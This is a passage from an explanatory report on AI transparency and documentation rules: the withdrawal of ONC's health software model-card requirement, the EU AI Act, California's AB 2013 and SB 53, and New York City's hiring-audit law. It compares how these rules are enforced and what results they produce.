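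Bonta answered the concern about uneven treatment by saying that certification influences the whole market because so many hospitals and doctors use certified software. He also argued that ONC had considered only the burden on developers. Federal law forbids health providers to discriminate, and it requires them to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age and similar factors. Without the card, hospitals still have to make those efforts, but vendors no longer have to give them the information. ONC's change might therefore move some of the cost from a few dozen or a few hundred software companies to thousands of hospitals, each asking the same questions.

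One of Bonta's examples is a widely used program that was meant to find patients who needed extra care but predicted their future costs instead. Black patients often had less access to care and so cost less, and a 2019 study in *Science* found that the program underestimated their needs. A card stating that the program predicted costs might have alerted a careful buyer, but another buyer could have read it and seen no problem, just as the developers apparently saw none.

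#### Clinicians or purchasers?

ONC and its critics partly disagree about who the cards were for. Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read them at the bedside but argues that clinicians were never the main readers. Some commenters on the proposal made the same point and named the hospital teams responsible for AI governance, purchasing and safety as readers.

Measures of how much model cards are used should separate the people who choose a tool from the people who work with it. Suppose a hospital has 800 clinicians and a committee of five that approves new tools. The committee reads the card for a sepsis alert, sees that the vendor tested it only on younger patients and chooses another product. The 800 clinicians never open a card. Only 0.6% of the possible readers looked at the card, yet it changed which tool every patient got. A count of clinicians' clicks would miss that effect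 entirely.

This argument is plausible and fits what engineers have told researchers about using cards to rule models out, but there is little good evidence for it. *ONC HTI-1*, an online guide to the rule, says the requirement led several major academic medical centres to adopt the model card as a standard format for governing AI. If so, the rule changed how those hospitals work. But the guide gives no data, and large academic centres have specialist staff that small rural hospitals lack.

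ONC's complaint mentioned administrators as well as doctors and nurses, so ONC had given purchasers some thought. But its first reason concerned use "during care delivery", and the rule had put the information inside the clinical software, whereas a purchasing committee needs the card before the hospital buys the product. If purchasers were the real readers, HTI-1 may have required roughly the right information but put it in an inconvenient place.

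#### The final rule

ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December, except for some provisions that start on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. At the beginning of December, the source-attribute requirement would therefore remain in force for nearly four more weeks.

ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification requirements and revising seven. It removed 14, revised seven and left 39 unchanged, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). It still dropped the source attributes and the related risk-management duties as planned, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the comments on this part of the proposal opposed the change.

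ONC's final reasons were similar to its original ones. It said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It added that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination. But many decision tools in patient records fall outside the FDA's device reviews, according to Nonalgorithmic, so only the discrimination rule remains for those tools.

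The EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, but it was still studying the details. ONC forecasts that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion; the earlier $3 billion was also a forecast. The $1.55 billion is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7% a year (108.1 ÷ 0.07 is about 1,544). It covers all the changes in the rule, and Pennic gives no separate figure for the cards.

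Hospitals can still use their contracts to ask for the 31 items, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group may get them, but a small hospital has less bargaining power and may not have anyone who knows what to ask.

#### Checking the results instead

Nonalgorithmic contrasts the end of the cards with WISeR, a pilot scheme in which private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, should approve certain treatments in advance. According to records released after a lawsuit, officials sent compliance demands to four of the six companies in the pilot's first three months, over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved about 58% of them, which raised the total to 84%.

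A high reversal rate doesn't necessarily mean the AI was faulty, because the scheme may be designed to send every doubtful case to a person. But a description of the tool written before launch couldn't have included this rate. Officials had it because someone recorded the outcome of each request. They then didn't disclose the compliance demands until the lawsuit, so patients and hospitals learned about the problems late.

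### General AI laws

Lawmakers in Europe and California have turned parts of the datasheet and the system card into legal duties. Most of these duties are too new to judge by their results, but they differ in ways that should affect what companies write.

#### The EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to produce three kinds of documentation. They must keep technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can ask to see. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. And they must publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of many open models are exempt from the first two duties but must still publish the summary.

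The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. In it, developers list the main types of data, the large public datasets and, for text and images taken from the web, the most heavily used sites. A news publisher could use the list of sites to find out whether a developer had drawn heavily on its own, which it can't learn from Anthropic's latest system card. A small site that supplied a few hundred pages would probably not appear.

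These developers have until August 2027 to document models that were already on the market when the duties began, so a missing summary for an older model may still be legal. For newer models, they have faced possible fines for only four months, because the Commission gained the power to impose them on 2 August 2026.

The law improves on most voluntary cards by requiring different information for different readers. A developer can tell the AI Office more about the training process than it would publish, which answers part of the companies' argument about trade secrets. The disadvantage is that nobody outside the companies and the authorities can see the private documentation or score how complete it is.

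#### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians to post a summary of their training data, including its sources or owners, its size, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when people collected it. Datasheets cover the same kinds of questions, and the leading companies had answered them poorly, as their low scores for training data in the Foundation Model Transparency Index show.

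The act requires only a "high-level summary" and doesn't specify how detailed it must be. It also sets no penalty and assigns no agency to check compliance, although the state could try to enforce it through general consumer law. A company could write only "publicly available web pages and licensed data" and argue that it had complied, and anyone counting published summaries would count this as a success.

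Some companies evidently think the act could require more than that. Just before it took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing among other things that it would force developers to reveal trade secrets. xAI had already received a low score from researchers without publishing much more about its data, so the lawsuit suggests that a legal duty can put more pressure on a company than a low score does.

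#### California's SB 53

SB 53 also took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, a subject on which the leading companies already published a great deal. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes summaries of their risk assessments and of any part outside evaluators played, so system cards for these models are no longer entirely voluntary.

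Beyond requiring documentation, the law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires companies to follow their own frameworks. If a company writes that it will run a certain test before every release and then skips it, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A company might respond by doing what it promised, or by promising less, since a vague framework is much harder to violate.

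The new laws already seem to have had one effect on content, since OpenAI now covers harmful manipulation again. Late publication should also become rarer, because the report is due by the time the model is released. The main system cards of autumn 2026 came out promptly, but Anthropic and OpenAI often published promptly before the law, so this is only weak evidence that the law had an effect.

The penalty is probably too small to deter a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. But an official finding that the company had lied about safety could cost it far more in lost customers and lawsuits.

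### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has had a general law of this kind for longer, with poor results. Its Local Law 144 covers employers who use software to score or rank job applicants or staff seeking promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and disclose the tool's use to applicants. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

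For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit results and notices to applicants. They found audit results from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%), so even applicants who knew about the law and looked for these documents would usually have found neither.

Some of the more than 95% of employers without a public audit may not have broken the law, because it applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their software does. A company that lets a recruiter glance at the software's ranking can decide that it is exempt and doesn't have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt, has ignored the law or doesn't use such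 software.

The city agency relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants who don't know that software scored them are unlikely to complain about a missing notice. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency's work. The agency had checked the websites of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same websites more closely and found at least 17 possible cases.

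Fines start at $500, and each day can count as a separate violation, so they could add up for an employer who gets caught. Publishing an audit may still seem riskier, because one that shows a tool favouring men over women could give a rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit that they would otherwise lack. Gebru and colleagues had warned that datasheets might expose companies to legal risk in the same way.

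The law might still have changed employers' behavior in ways the counts miss. An employer could have audited its tool, disliked the results and stopped using it, and would then have had nothing to publish. That employer would look to outsiders as though it had done nothing, like the team that abandons its dataset after reading a datasheet's questions.

### Which features go with better results?

Documentation requirements have worked best when compliance is checked before a deadline. NeurIPS authors can't get a paper accepted without the required documents, and health record software couldn't keep its certification without a way to show source attributes. Some dataset platforms get a similar result by asking for a licence on their forms, and every dataset on OpenML and UC Irvine had one. New York's agency checks afterwards, if at all, and nearly all of the employers' websites lacked the required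 documents.

These successes were mostly in getting people to include a document or a simple fact. Requirements are harder to enforce the more thought they demand from writers. NeurIPS reviewers accepted many dataset papers with weak material on ethics and data management. A reviewer can see at once that a licence is missing, but judging whether a section on consent is adequate takes time and expertise, and checking whether it is true may be impossible without the data.

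The effect of penalties is harder to assess. Loss of certification was probably the most serious threat of all for the companies that faced it, but ONC still couldn't point to a hospital that had benefited. Penalizing a company for not writing a document doesn't make anyone else read it. Compliance was very low in New York, where fines were small, but weak checking or the loophole could each explain that on its own. Europe's penalties are the largest, and it is too early to tell what they will achieve.

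Specifying who should read the cards might have helped HTI-1 most. ONC judged the cards largely by whether clinicians used them during care, while many of the rule's defenders had purchasers in mind. If the rule had required vendors to give the cards to a hospital's purchasing committee before a sale, ONC could have asked those committees a year later whether the cards had affected their decisions. This argument rests on one failure, though, and none of these rules provides a case in which lawmakers named a reader and someone then measured better decisions.

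Half a dozen rules are too few to separate the effects of these features. New York's law combines weak checking with small fines and a vague scope, and it applies to employers who would rather not publish. NeurIPS checks every paper before accepting it, but it deals with researchers who want to publish. Only the figures on code compare behaviour before and after a requirement, and they have no comparison group. The evidence is enough to conclude that a requirement is likely to fail if hardly anyone checks compliance, but not to estimate how much a well-checked requirement would improve the models and datasets themselves.
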